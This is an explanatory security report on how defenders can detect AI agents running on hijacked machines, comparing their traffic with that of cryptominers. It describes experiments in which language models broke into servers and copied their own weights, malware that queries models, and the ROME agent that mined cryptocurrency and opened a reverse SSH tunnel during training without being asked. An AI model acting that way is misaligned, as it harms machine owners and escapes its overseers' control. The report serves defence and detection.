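A miner depends on a pool or a blockchain node, while an AI agent depends on a language model. The model can run on the stolen machine or on someone else's server, and the agent's traffic is very different in each case.

An agent that runs its own model first needs the model's weights, a file of learned numbers. It usually gets them in one very large transfer and can then reason without any outside connection. An agent can instead use a hosted model, which a provider runs and offers over the internet through an interface (API). *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) notes that such an agent can be a script of a few dozen lines, but it has to contact the provider every time it needs a decision.

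### How large the weights are

The size of the file follows from the number of learned numbers, called parameters, and the precision with which the file stores them:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 or 8 bits per parameter. Rounding them to 4 bits makes the file smaller but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under five minutes. At the earlier estimate of 8 megabytes a day, one miner would take about 12 years to produce as much traffic.

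| Model | Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Equivalent mining traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 4 | 35 GB | 4.7 minutes | 47 minutes | 12 years |
| 27 billion parameters | 16 | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 72 minutes | 18 years |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | about 8 | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours | 41 years |
| One trillion parameters | 4 | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 11 hours | 171 years |

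The 119 gigabytes in the third row is the size that Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) give in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* for the files they copied. That is 7.8 bits for each of the model's 122 billion parameters. The "A10B" in the name means the model uses only about 10 billion parameters for each word or word fragment it produces. This saves computation, but all the files still have to cross the network.

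The times assume that the line is otherwise idle and the server at the other end is equally fast. A thief could deliberately slow the download. Spread over 30 days, the 119 gigabytes would need only about 370 kilobits a second, less than a video call uses. The machine would still receive 4 gigabytes a day, about 500 times what a miner exchanges.

Even heavily sampled flow records would show the transfer. The 119 gigabytes fill at least 80 million packets, so sampling one in a thousand would still leave about 80,000, compared with 59 from a day of mining. But the transfer happens only once, so someone who starts recording the next day will miss it. A miner active that day will still be exchanging messages with its pool.

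### An experiment in copying a model between machines

Air and colleagues tested whether agents could break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. The prompt told the agent to attack a named server, steal a login for SSH (the standard program for controlling remote machines), and copy the model and its supporting software. Each server had one planted weakness and no further defences. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 attempts and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48, excluding runs in which the model refused.

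In a typical successful run, the agent first probed the target's web application and used its weakness to get the login. It then connected over SSH and checked whether the machine had a suitable graphics processor (GPU) and enough disk space. In most successful runs, it sent the weights directly from the first machine, using one of three common copying methods. Finally, it installed vLLM, a program that runs models and answers requests, and sent the new copy some test questions.

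Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, but that includes the whole procedure, not just the transfer of the weights. In most runs, both "machines" were also containers (isolated environments) on the same physical server, so the weights crossed only a virtual network. These times are therefore a poor guide to how long a transfer would take over the internet.

In a second test, the team rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model copied itself to the second machine, the copy attacked the third, and so on, without human help. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If the files held 16 bits per parameter, each copy was about 54 gigabytes, and sending it within an average step would have required at least 134 megabits a second. Many office connections can't upload that fast, though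 good servers can.

The finished copies needed no outside service to keep reasoning, but they needed a powerful machine. Even the smaller model ran on a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so far fewer stolen computers could host such an agent than could mine Monero.

Some of the tests combined the two designs. Claude Opus 4.6 is a hosted model and can't copy its own weights, because its users have no access to them. Air and colleagues had it install Qwen's weights instead, and it succeeded in 29 of 36 runs without a refusal. The controlling machine's traffic in such a run would include calls to a provider as well as the large transfer.

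Several experts think the size of the file helps defenders. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes over a monitored company network would probably cause a lot of suspicious traffic. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, also expects the secret spread of a current model to be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Neither source measured detection, and Air and colleagues point out that organisations working with AI routinely move files of this size.

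Hintze also tested whether a model could reproduce without sending its weights. In one experiment, a 1,791-byte program trained a small model to write out the same program, which could then train the next model. At 32 bits per parameter, the model's weights would take up 4.7 megabytes, about 2,600 times the size of the program. But the model learned only to repeat the program.

For a general-purpose model, copying the file is still much easier. Hintze also had a model with 600 million parameters teach a new one by generating training text. This took billions of tokens (words and word fragments) and days of GPU time, and passed on only part of the knowledge. At roughly 4 bytes per token, a billion tokens of text take up 4 gigabytes, while the model's weights take up only 1.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. If the two models were on different machines, teaching would create more traffic than copying.

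### Where the weights come from

The most obvious source of model weights is a public repository such as Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the site had 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026, and mentions a model with a second copy on the Ollama service. In some successful runs by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, although nothing in the prompt suggested this.

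A thief can also put the weights on a rented server or use a machine that already has a model. Programs such as Ollama let people run models on their own hardware, and malware on that hardware can send requests to those models. In that case, the lawful owner already transferred the weights when installing the model.

| Source of the weights | What the DNS log shows | What flow records show |
|---|---|---|
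| Public repository | The repository's name, and often that of its download servers | Tens or hundreds of gigabytes coming in over ordinary encrypted web connections |
| Mirror or the thief's own server | An unfamiliar name, or nothing if the agent has the numerical address | The same volume from an unlisted address |
| Another infected machine | Often nothing | A very large transfer, for example over SSH |
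| A model already on the machine | Nothing | No new transfer |

With the third source, the connection can start outside the victim's network, whereas a miner's starts inside it. In the direct copies by Air and colleagues, the agent on the first machine logged in to the new victim and sent it the file. If the two machines belong to different organisations, the first organisation can observe a large upload and the second a large incoming transfer. If both machines are inside the same network, a sensor at its edge does not detect the transfer.

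### Routes to a hosted model

Hosted models are available through other providers as well as the companies that develop them. Canale and Soulis distinguish several routes, and the server address in a single setting of the agent's software often determines which one it uses.

| Route | Examples | What the DNS log shows | What a flow record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | OpenAI, Anthropic | The name of the provider's API | The provider's address, or that of a delivery network that many companies share |
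| Cloud reseller | Azure OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock | A cloud company's domain, often with a customer's own subdomain | A cloud address, possibly shared with other services |
| Aggregator | OpenRouter | The aggregator's name, whichever model the agent uses | The aggregator's or a delivery network's address |
| Platform for open-weight models | Groq, Together AI | The platform's name | The platform's or a delivery network's address |
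| Relay | LiteLLM on a rented server | Any name the operator chooses, or nothing | An unlisted address |
| Local server | Ollama, LM Studio | Nothing | Nothing, unless the model runs on another machine |

A relay works for an agent roughly as a proxy pool does for a miner. It forwards the agent's requests to a provider, so anyone monitoring the victim's network sees only connections to the relay. It can also keep the provider's access key off the stolen machine, much as a proxy pool hides the thief's wallet.

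In a larger outbreak, infected machines could share a local model. vLLM can answer requests from other computers, so one infected machine with a good GPU could serve many weaker ones. Their requests would stay inside the network, like the traffic between miners and an internal relay.

Services on a shared delivery network can use the same IP address, so the address in a flow record may not show which service the machine contacted. The name from the preceding DNS lookup can, but Canale and Soulis found that Windows kept this name in its cache for only one to five minutes. The organisation's resolver log keeps it longer, and the TLS handshake may also contain it.

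The thief also needs access to the model, usually through a secret key. Fishbein's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists free accounts, stolen keys and unprotected model servers among the ways to get it. One provider, Groq, allowed 1,000 free requests a day for a model with 70 billion parameters, and a thief can open more accounts with disposable email addresses.

Old stolen keys were a poor way to reach a model. Fishbein and a colleague found 647 keys in files uploaded to VirusTotal, and about 99.5% no longer worked. Open servers were more dependable. An earlier survey by two security companies found more than 175,000 exposed Ollama machines, and some of the LocalAI servers in Fishbein's own scan forwarded requests to paid providers using their owners' keys. A defender would see traffic to any of these servers as a connection to an unfamiliar address, not to a model provider.

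### What a hosted agent exchanges while it works

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 runs of agents that used hosted models, capturing 104 gigabytes in 276,417 connections. The averages below come from these totals and include the web pages, files and other data that the agents fetched for their tasks.

| Kind of task | Runs | Traffic per run | Connections per run |
|---|---|---|---|
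| Programming and other computing work | 516 | 65 MB | 40 |
| General questions | 1,014 | 16 MB | 88 |
| Assessing scientific evidence | 853 | 10 MB | 50 |
| Operating applications | 315 | 47 MB | 219 |
| Writing attack code and attacking test systems | 416 | 74 MB | 132 |
| All runs | 3,114 | 33 MB | 89 |

An average run used about as much data as four days of mining, but spread it over many connections. The total depended heavily on the task.

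Li and colleagues divided each run into steps, such as a search or a piece of programming, and found an average of about 13 per run. The traffic came in bursts, typically near the start of a step, when the agent contacted the model, used a tool and sent the result back for analysis. If each step needed only one request to the model, Groq's free allowance would cover fewer than 80 runs of average length a day.

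Searching the web and fetching a page could look quite different on the network. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, searched the web, the model's provider ran the search, so nearly all the traffic went to that provider. A defender can miss such a search. When Claude Code fetched a page, the machine it was running on looked up the website and downloaded the content. Claude Code also used a DeepSeek model in the example that Li and colleagues describe, so recognising the agent's software does not tell a defender which provider to look for.

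Uploads can grow during a run. In the common request format that Akamai describes, each request contains the conversation so far, because the model needs it to produce the next reply. If every step adds *s* bytes and the agent makes *N* requests without compression, the total upload is about:

total upload = *s* × *N*(*N* + 1) / 2

If each step adds 4 kilobytes to the conversation and the agent resends all of it with every request, 13 requests total 364 kilobytes and 100 requests total about 20 megabytes. The hundredth request is a hundred times as large as the first. In practice the growth is less regular, because some services store the conversation and many agents shorten it when it gets too long.

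### Malware that has already called models

LameHug was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). The Russian state-backed group APT28 used it against Ukraine in 2025. LameHug sent fixed requests to a Qwen model through Hugging Face's API and received Windows commands, which it ran to gather system information and documents. The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025) reports that it then uploaded the results to the attackers' server by SFTP, a file-transfer method, or in web requests.

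The infected machine therefore contacted two outside services, and the stolen documents went to the second. An observer could not have told from contact with Hugging Face alone whether the machine was downloading weights or using a running model, because the company provides both. The volume of traffic distinguishes them, since a set of weights takes up gigabytes, compared with kilobytes for a few commands.

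Sources disagree on how LameHug got access to Hugging Face. Cato Networks (2025) counted about 270 Hugging Face access tokens, and Google thought they were probably stolen. Fishbein cites an analysis that found no token in the malware, and suggests that the operators used free accounts. If Cato's count is right, the operators could have lost many tokens and kept operating.

Other malware has used models to write code. PROMPTFLUX, which Google considered experimental, contained a key for Google's Gemini API and asked the model to disguise the malware's own code. One version was meant to do this once an hour, while a miner submits thousands of shares a day. HONESTCUE sent Gemini a prompt and received source code that downloaded more malware, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The attacker stored some of this malware on Discord's content delivery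 network, so a defender could see a short exchange with Google followed by a download from Discord.

None of these three programs was a full agent, because the attackers had fixed most of the procedure in advance. CLOSEDQUORUM comes closer. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes it as malware that can choose its actions without an operator. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that it can consult DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before each action, and that it keeps working if one service is unavailable. It then follows the most common answer.

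On the network, this would appear as repeated calls from one machine to several competing providers. But the evidence comes from the program's code. Neely (2026) points out in *When command and control moves into model APIs* that the public sample contained only dummy keys. Cisco Talos, the security team that analysed the sample, had not confirmed any real attack.

Malware can also use the victim's own access to AI models. QUIETVAULT, which Google observed in real operations, used AI programs installed on the infected machine to look for passwords and other secrets, then uploaded what it found to GitHub. *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims' OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a newer program that can fall back on its victims' keys. In both cases, the machine might contact a provider that its owner uses every day. PROMPTLOCK, a research prototype of ransomware, avoided outside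 providers by sending its requests to an Ollama server on the infected machine.

Malware that contacts a model service may not be using a model. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor that communicated with its attackers through OpenAI's Assistants API. The infected machine regularly checked the attackers' account, collected encrypted commands and posted the encrypted results there. The attackers could set the time between checks. OpenAI found that the account had never used a model.

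Akamai found malware that sent stolen data to a program on Tencent's cloud at the path `/v1/chat/completions`, which OpenAI made popular for model requests. The messages lacked the usual fields, including the model name, and Akamai concluded that the path was camouflage. TLS would hide the path from a network observer, who would see only a connection to Tencent.

### The traffic of the task itself

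The agent's actions create further traffic, whatever design the thief chooses. It may search the web, log in to accounts, make payments, download programs or copy itself to other machines. None of this traffic has a fixed format like Stratum. An agent that breaks into servers will scan addresses and open SSH connections, while one that writes fraudulent messages may mostly contact email services.

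A miner needs only its pool to make money for the thief, but an agent can use separate services to receive instructions, run its model and deliver stolen data or money. If the model runs on the stolen machine and the instructions arrived with its weights, the agent may contact no other machine until it has something to deliver.

| | Miner | Agent with its own model | Agent with a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
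| Volume | At most about 8 MB a day | Often 35 to 500 GB once, then only the traffic of its tasks | 10 to 74 MB per run on average, depending on the task |
| Direction | Small messages both ways | Inbound to the new machine; outbound from an infected machine that sends a copy | Requests that can grow with the conversation, shorter replies, and downloads for the task |
| Rhythm | Steady for hours or days | One long transfer, then no necessary traffic | Bursts at each step, with nothing required between tasks |
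| Required counterpart | A pool, a proxy or a blockchain node, for as long as it mines | A source of weights, once, unless the machine already has a model | A working model service and usually a key, for as long as it reasons |
| Ease of changing it | Easy with a fallback pool or a proxy, but the exchange of jobs and shares stays | Easy before the transfer, since many sources can hold the same file; unnecessary afterwards | Often one address setting and a new key, though another model may work less well |

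## Detecting and blocking an AI agent's traffic

Few organisations have reason to mine cryptocurrency, so a connection to a mining pool is suspicious in itself. Connections to AI models are routine by comparison; Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 75% of knowledge workers said they used generative AI at work. A defender looking for a thief's agent therefore has to tell its traffic apart from that of lawful software that contacts the same services.

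### Lists of model services

Model providers, like public pools, publish their addresses so that customers can connect, and a defender can collect both kinds of address in the same way. Canale and Soulis collected providers' addresses for Agent Detector, a program that looks for unapproved agents on Windows computers. In November 2026 its list had 184 entries, including 50 for model providers, 29 for platforms that run open-weight models and 25 for aggregators. Only seven were for relays, all publicly known resellers. A relay that a thief sets up for one campaign would be missing, just as unadvertised proxy pools are missing from pool lists.

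Anthropic publishes address ranges dedicated to its API, so a defender can identify the service from the address in a flow record alone. OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq use shared delivery networks, so identifying them also requires the preceding DNS lookup.

Canale and Soulis measured how quickly that evidence disappears from the machine itself. In each of three trials, they ran one test agent for each of the four services, let it keep a single connection open, and checked it every 15 seconds for six minutes. All twelve agents stayed connected to the end, but after 295 seconds Agent Detector could no longer identify the service behind any of the connections, because the DNS entry had left the computer's cache. It could identify Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq for two to five minutes. OpenAI's DNS entries last a minute at most, and in one trial Agent Detector never identified the service.

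An hourly check of the cache would therefore usually miss an agent that keeps its connection open. The defender has to search the organisation's resolver log back to when the connection opened, which may be hours earlier.

A match with the list is also weaker evidence than a match with a pool. It shows only that some program on the machine contacted a model service, and that program could be a chatbot, an approved coding assistant or a thief's agent. The list is most useful for machines with a narrow job. A database server that suddenly starts calling a model provider deserves as much attention as one that contacts a pool, but the same call from a programmer's laptop is almost no evidence of a thief's agent.

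### Searching messages and probing servers

Rules that search packet contents catch many miners because Stratum version 1 is often unencrypted. Hosted models normally accept only TLS connections, so a sensor at the network's edge cannot search the text of an agent's requests to them. An organisation can run a proxy that decrypts outgoing web traffic, but the proxy would also decrypt the prompts of every employee who uses the same services.

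Content rules may still work inside the network. Ollama's server normally accepts unencrypted requests on port 11434. If one infected machine runs a model for several others, an internal sensor could search the others' requests for typical fields such as the model's name and the list of messages.

Active probing also works, in part, on model services. Canale and Soulis built test agents that called real providers with an invalid key, and the providers returned code 401, the standard web error for a failed login. A defender without an account can therefore get a reply from a model service, much as a probe with the wrong wallet gets an error from a mining pool. But many other web services also return code 401, so the defender would have to recognise the format or wording of the error. Servers that require no key are easier to identify, which is why earlier scans could count exposed Ollama machines.

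An organisation learns less from probing a model server than from probing a mining pool, even when the reply is clear. The model server's reply confirms only that it offers a common service, whereas a pool's reply confirms that it handles an activity the organisation probably doesn't want. A server that supplied model weights may be an ordinary file server, and probing it would not show what it had sent.

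### Recognising agents by packet size and timing

Agents' encrypted traffic has patterns. Zhang, Deng and colleagues recorded the connections between users and 50 hosted agents in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025). An agent that makes images, for example, first produces a text description, then waits, then causes a large burst of traffic, while a conversation without tools produces a more even flow.

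Their program, AgentPrint, divides the traffic into short time slices and counts the packets and bytes in each. A convolutional neural network then compares these counts with those of known agents. AgentPrint identified the correct agent in 86.7% of cases, with an F1 score of 0.866 averaged over the 50 agents. It recognised five broad kinds of behaviour, such as searching the web, with 94.1% accuracy. When the test included agents missing from the training data, the median F1 score for the 50 known agents stayed above 0.80.

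These results depended on carefully chosen prompts. The researchers asked each agent what it could do and wrote requests to trigger its main functions, because casual questions left few distinctive patterns. Real users also ask casual questions, so AgentPrint would probably make more mistakes on their traffic.

The larger difficulty is that AgentPrint examines traffic between a user and an agent running on a company's servers. On a stolen machine, the agent runs locally, and its traffic goes to its model and to the services it uses for its task. AgentPrint also needs samples of each agent it is supposed to recognise, and defenders won't have samples of a script that a thief has just written. Miners are easier to recognise because they all have to exchange jobs and shares with a pool.

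The researchers present AgentPrint as a threat to privacy, and a defender who used it would create that threat. The researchers tried to guess each person's occupation, out of 12 categories, from the agents that person used. Three guesses included the right category for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs with high exposure to AI, and for 69.1% of 49 real participants. Three random guesses would include it 25% of the time if the categories were equally common.

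### Thirteen methods tested on malicious runs

Li and colleagues recorded traffic at the machine that runs the agent, which is closer to the problem a defender faces. They tested 13 existing methods on their ANT dataset. Five methods classified individual connections. The other eight, designed to recognise websites from encrypted traffic, examined the traffic of a whole run. They hid the IP addresses, so the methods had to work mainly from packet sizes, directions and times.

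The test had 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones, so a program that labeled every run harmless would be right 90.4% of the time. All 13 methods classified more than 90% of the runs correctly, but seven caught fewer than half of the malicious ones. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Correct, of 209 runs | Malicious runs caught, of 20 | Harmless runs flagged, of 189 |
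|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every run harmless | 189 (90.4%) | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | 189 (90.4%) | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 193 (92.3%) | 4 | 0 |
| TFusion | 195 (93.3%) | 6 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 204 (97.6%) | 17 | 2 |
| Tik-Tok | 205 (98.1%) | At least 16 | At most 4 |

Tik-Tok, which combines the direction of packets with their timing, was the most accurate. It made four mistakes in total, so it must have caught at least 16 of the malicious runs. It classified only one more run correctly than Deep Fingerprinting did, which is too small a difference to say which is better.

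The malicious tasks were attacking a deliberately vulnerable web shop, writing attack code, and trying to escape from a restricted Python environment. Four of the methods, including TFusion, caught nearly all the attacks on the shop and none of the other malicious runs. An attack on a website causes scans and unusual requests, which change the traffic. Writing attack code produces much the same traffic as writing any other code, because the difference is in the encrypted text.

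The better methods would still be unreliable on a real network. If one run in 5,000 were malicious, only about one in 63 of Deep Fingerprinting's alarms would be real. Li and colleagues also split each task's runs at random between training and test data, so every method was tested on malicious tasks it had trained on. An unfamiliar task would probably be harder to recognise.

A more basic limit is that the dataset contains only agents, so the test measured whether malicious agent runs could be told from harmless ones, not whether agent traffic could be told from other traffic. Each run also had its own isolated network connection, whereas a hijacked office computer would mix the agent's traffic with browsing, email and updates. The hijacker could also use the computer to run an agent that does ordinary research or programming, which this test would count as harmless.

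The methods did worse at recognising the kind of task. The best of them assigned 72.7% of runs to the right one of five categories. Pooled over all methods, 35.1% of the runs that assessed scientific evidence were misclassified as general questions, since both kinds of task involve searching, reading and writing an answer.

Li and colleagues retrained eight methods on only the traffic between the agent and its model, and their average accuracy at recognising tasks rose by 5.6 percentage points. When they removed that traffic and kept the rest, accuracy fell by 4.3 points. A defender might therefore do better by examining the model's traffic alone. But to isolate it, the defender must know which connections lead to a model, which again requires a list of services.

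### Harmless programs that behave like agents

Canale and Soulis argue that a detector can never distinguish every agent from ordinary software by behaviour alone. They divide what a detector can observe about a program *p* into two parts. The behaviour β(*p*) covers the processes the program starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections. The identity ι(*p*) covers names, such as those of the software and the remote server.

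Suppose that an agent *a* and a harmless program *b* behave identically, so β(*a*) = β(*b*), but have different identities. Canale and Soulis call such a pair behavioural twins. Any detector *f* that uses only behaviour must then give both the same result:

*f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*)

A programmer can take an agent that contacts a model every few seconds and runs commands in between, then replace the model's address with that of a software catalogue. The result is an ordinary automation script with the same pattern of connections and processes. A detector that relies on these patterns either flags the harmless script or misses the agent.

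They tested this on one Windows laptop with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads, three of which were exact twins. They ran everything five times and counted a program as flagged if a detector flagged it in most runs.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Python or a similar program that has a connection on port 443 and starts a command shell | 9 | 4 |
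| Any program that does the same | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, which also uses the identity of the remote service | 12 | 0 |

The two behaviour-based rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`, a routine command for installing software. Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because its developers had corrected it after seeing its mistakes on some of these tests. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. The scans also began within seconds of each agent's start, while the DNS entries were still recent.

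In separate tests, Agent Detector missed an agent whose relay address was written into its code, one that ran for only five seconds, and one inside a virtual Linux system on the laptop. The first is the most relevant to theft, because a thief can easily avoid every listed service.

A defender with only network evidence has less information than any of these detectors, which could all check which programs were running. An approved program and a thief's script may look identical from outside the machine if they call the same provider.

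The argument proves that no behavioural detector can separate exact twins, but Canale and Soulis acknowledge that it does not prove that most agents have a twin in practice. Models often send their replies in small pieces as they produce them, and an agent may run a command just after a reply ends. A richer detector might recognise these features, but the test could not measure them because the artificial agents used invalid keys and received only errors.

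Some harmless traffic also looks like mining traffic, but a defender can compare a suspected miner's traffic with the times of new blocks, as MineHunter does. There is no similar public record to compare with an agent's calls to its model.

### Permitting only listed destinations

If a defender can't reliably recognise an agent, egress control is more promising. It limits which outbound connections a machine may make and how much data it may send. An allowlist stops a hosted agent whose model service is not on the list, even if nobody has recognised the agent.

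AI developers use allowlists for their own agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the system in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek runs agents during training. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own network permissions. The training software specifies which services a task may use. Small programs in the operating system then check each packet's address, port and protocol, and reject any packet that isn't permitted. In one example, a task may connect to the Python package repository PyPI but not to npm, the JavaScript equivalent. The permissions can change when a task moves to a new stage.

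DeepSeek introduced these controls mainly to keep agents from getting answers through unintended channels instead of solving their tasks. According to the paper, the controls address only part of the problem and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour, such as triggering operating system faults.

An allowlist may also permit more than its author intends. If the filter checks only the address and port, permitting one service on a shared delivery network may also permit others at the same address. A machine allowed to contact Hugging Face for data can also download model weights there or call a hosted model, as LameHug did. The SesameOp backdoor exchanged commands through OpenAI's service, so a rule permitting that service would have let the messages through.

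The allowlist has to be in place before an agent has its weights. After that, cutting the agent's connections keeps it from sending anything out, but it can still read and change files on the machine.

### Capping outbound traffic

Limits on traffic volume instead protect a model's weights from theft. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* described limits on the rate of outbound traffic as part of a stricter set of safeguards for its models. Because a model's weights are so large, a low limit makes copying them slow. Security systems can then raise an alarm about the unusual use of bandwidth and block the transfer before it finishes.

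The time needed is easy to calculate:

transfer time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 / permitted bits per second

The next table applies this to three of the file sizes from the previous section and to a day of mining.

| Data sent | Limit of 10 Mbit/s | Limit of 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 35 GB of weights | 7.8 hours | 3.2 days |
| 119 GB of weights | 26 hours | 11 days |
| 500 GB of weights | 4.6 days | 46 days |
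| One day of mining, at most 8 MB | 6 seconds | 64 seconds |

A limit that would delay the theft of a large model by weeks would not affect a miner. It would not stop an agent that uses a hosted model either, since an average run in the ANT dataset used only 33 megabytes.

A defender can base the limit on the time needed to notice and stop a transfer. If that takes five days, the limit must be below about 9.3 megabits a second to stop a 500-gigabyte file before all of it has been sent. The calculation should use the smallest copy a thief would find useful, because rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits before sending them cuts the transfer time to a quarter.

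The limit also has to apply to all the machines together. If 20 servers could each send 10 megabits a second, they could split the 500 gigabytes and finish in under six hours.

In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected eventually to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its systems. It also reported that setting the limits had a side benefit, which was forcing it to find out which data normally left its systems and why. A company that often sends large files would have to do the same work before it could set a useful limit.

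Limits on outbound traffic protect secret model weights where they are stored. They do little for the owner of a hijacked server that downloads a public model, because the large transfer is inbound. That owner could instead set an alarm for unusually large downloads, at least on servers that normally receive little data. Outbound limits would help if the hijacked server tried to send a copy of the model to its next victim.

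### What a model provider can do

A model provider can close an account or cancel a key, much as a mining pool can ban a wallet. The provider has better evidence of misuse because it receives the prompts and produces the replies, whereas the shares a pool receives look the same whether the miner is lawful or not. The provider may therefore recognise an agent that is breaking into servers even when the victim can see only encrypted traffic on its network.

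In the SesameOp case, OpenAI disabled the attackers' account and key after Microsoft reported them. Disabling an account immediately stops an agent that relies on a hosted model, because the agent can't choose its next action without the model's reply. If many infected machines share one relay and one account, closing the account stops them all, just as banning a proxy's account at a mining pool stops every miner behind the proxy.

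Thieves can prepare for this as they prepare for pool bans, by keeping spare keys or, like CLOSEDQUORUM, using several providers. An agent can also switch to an unprotected model server without the server owner's knowledge, in which case no provider has an account in the thief's name to close.

When malware uses its victim's own key, the provider sees a regular customer's account, and closing it would also stop the customer's lawful work. The victim can avoid this by cancelling the stolen key and issuing a new one. A defender who reports an incident should include the public IP address, the times of the calls and, if available, an identifier for the key, so that the provider can find the calls in its records.

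None of this works against an agent that runs its own weights, because it has no account and makes no calls to a provider. A public repository can remove the weights, but that doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded. A miner cut off from every pool and blockchain node earns nothing, but such an agent can keep working on whatever it can still reach, so the defender has to find the machine and remove the agent from it.

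### Two cases in which mining raised the alarm

In two recent incidents involving AI systems, defenders noticed mining before anything else. The first happened at Alibaba during the training of ROME, a model designed to work as an agent. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. ROME could call tools and run code during this training.

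According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. They included traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems. The team first suspected an outside intruder or misconfigured egress controls, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

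The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its records of the training. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code, and the team found from the model's logs that the agent had started those actions itself. The agent had used some of the servers' graphics processors for mining and had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection through which an outside computer can reach back into the machine. None of the task prompts included a request for mining or a tunnel.

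The paper doesn't say how the firewall recognised the mining, and it names no coin or pool, so the case can't show which detection method worked. The traffic looked like an ordinary break-in, and only the training records connected it to the agent. A strict allowlist would probably have blocked the tunnel, which led to an external address. If the agent had only written code and contacted permitted services, the firewall might never have raised an alarm.

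The second case involved an AI gateway, a server that passes an organisation's requests to hosted models. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, which reprints Darktrace's account, describes a rented Amazon server named LiteLLM-Proxy with access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Its SSH port was open to the internet, and outside addresses made many short connection attempts that looked like password guessing. Darktrace could not confirm that any succeeded.

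On 12 June 2026 the server downloaded 3.42 megabytes from an address that appeared to host the mining program XMRig. A few minutes later it began connecting repeatedly to a pool on port 443. Darktrace gives the pool's name as `pool.hasvault.pro`, probably a misspelling of the address of HashVault, a public Monero pool. A single encrypted connection on that port would have looked normal. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) reports that the destination, the number of connections and the lack of similar traffic elsewhere revealed the miner. Darktrace alerted the customer, and the server was soon offline.

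This was an ordinary mining attack on an unusual target. Sean Malone, security chief at BeyondTrust, told SiliconANGLE that the pattern had been familiar since at least 2018. The target was not unique, though. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz recorded mining among the attacks on decoy AI servers it ran for 90 days.

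An intruder who wanted to run an agent could have used the gateway's own access to Bedrock. That would have required no mining program, large download or new destination, because the server already called hosted models as part of its normal operation. The calls might have stood out by their number or timing, but a list of suspicious addresses would not have caught them.

Amazon's activity records would have been a better place to look. The day after the mining, Darktrace noticed a different account in the same customer's cloud trying to list Bedrock's models and call one. The attempts failed, and KBI.Media reports too little evidence to link them to the miner. The account had also made an unusual request from an address in Vietnam, although most of its earlier activity came from Amazon's addresses.
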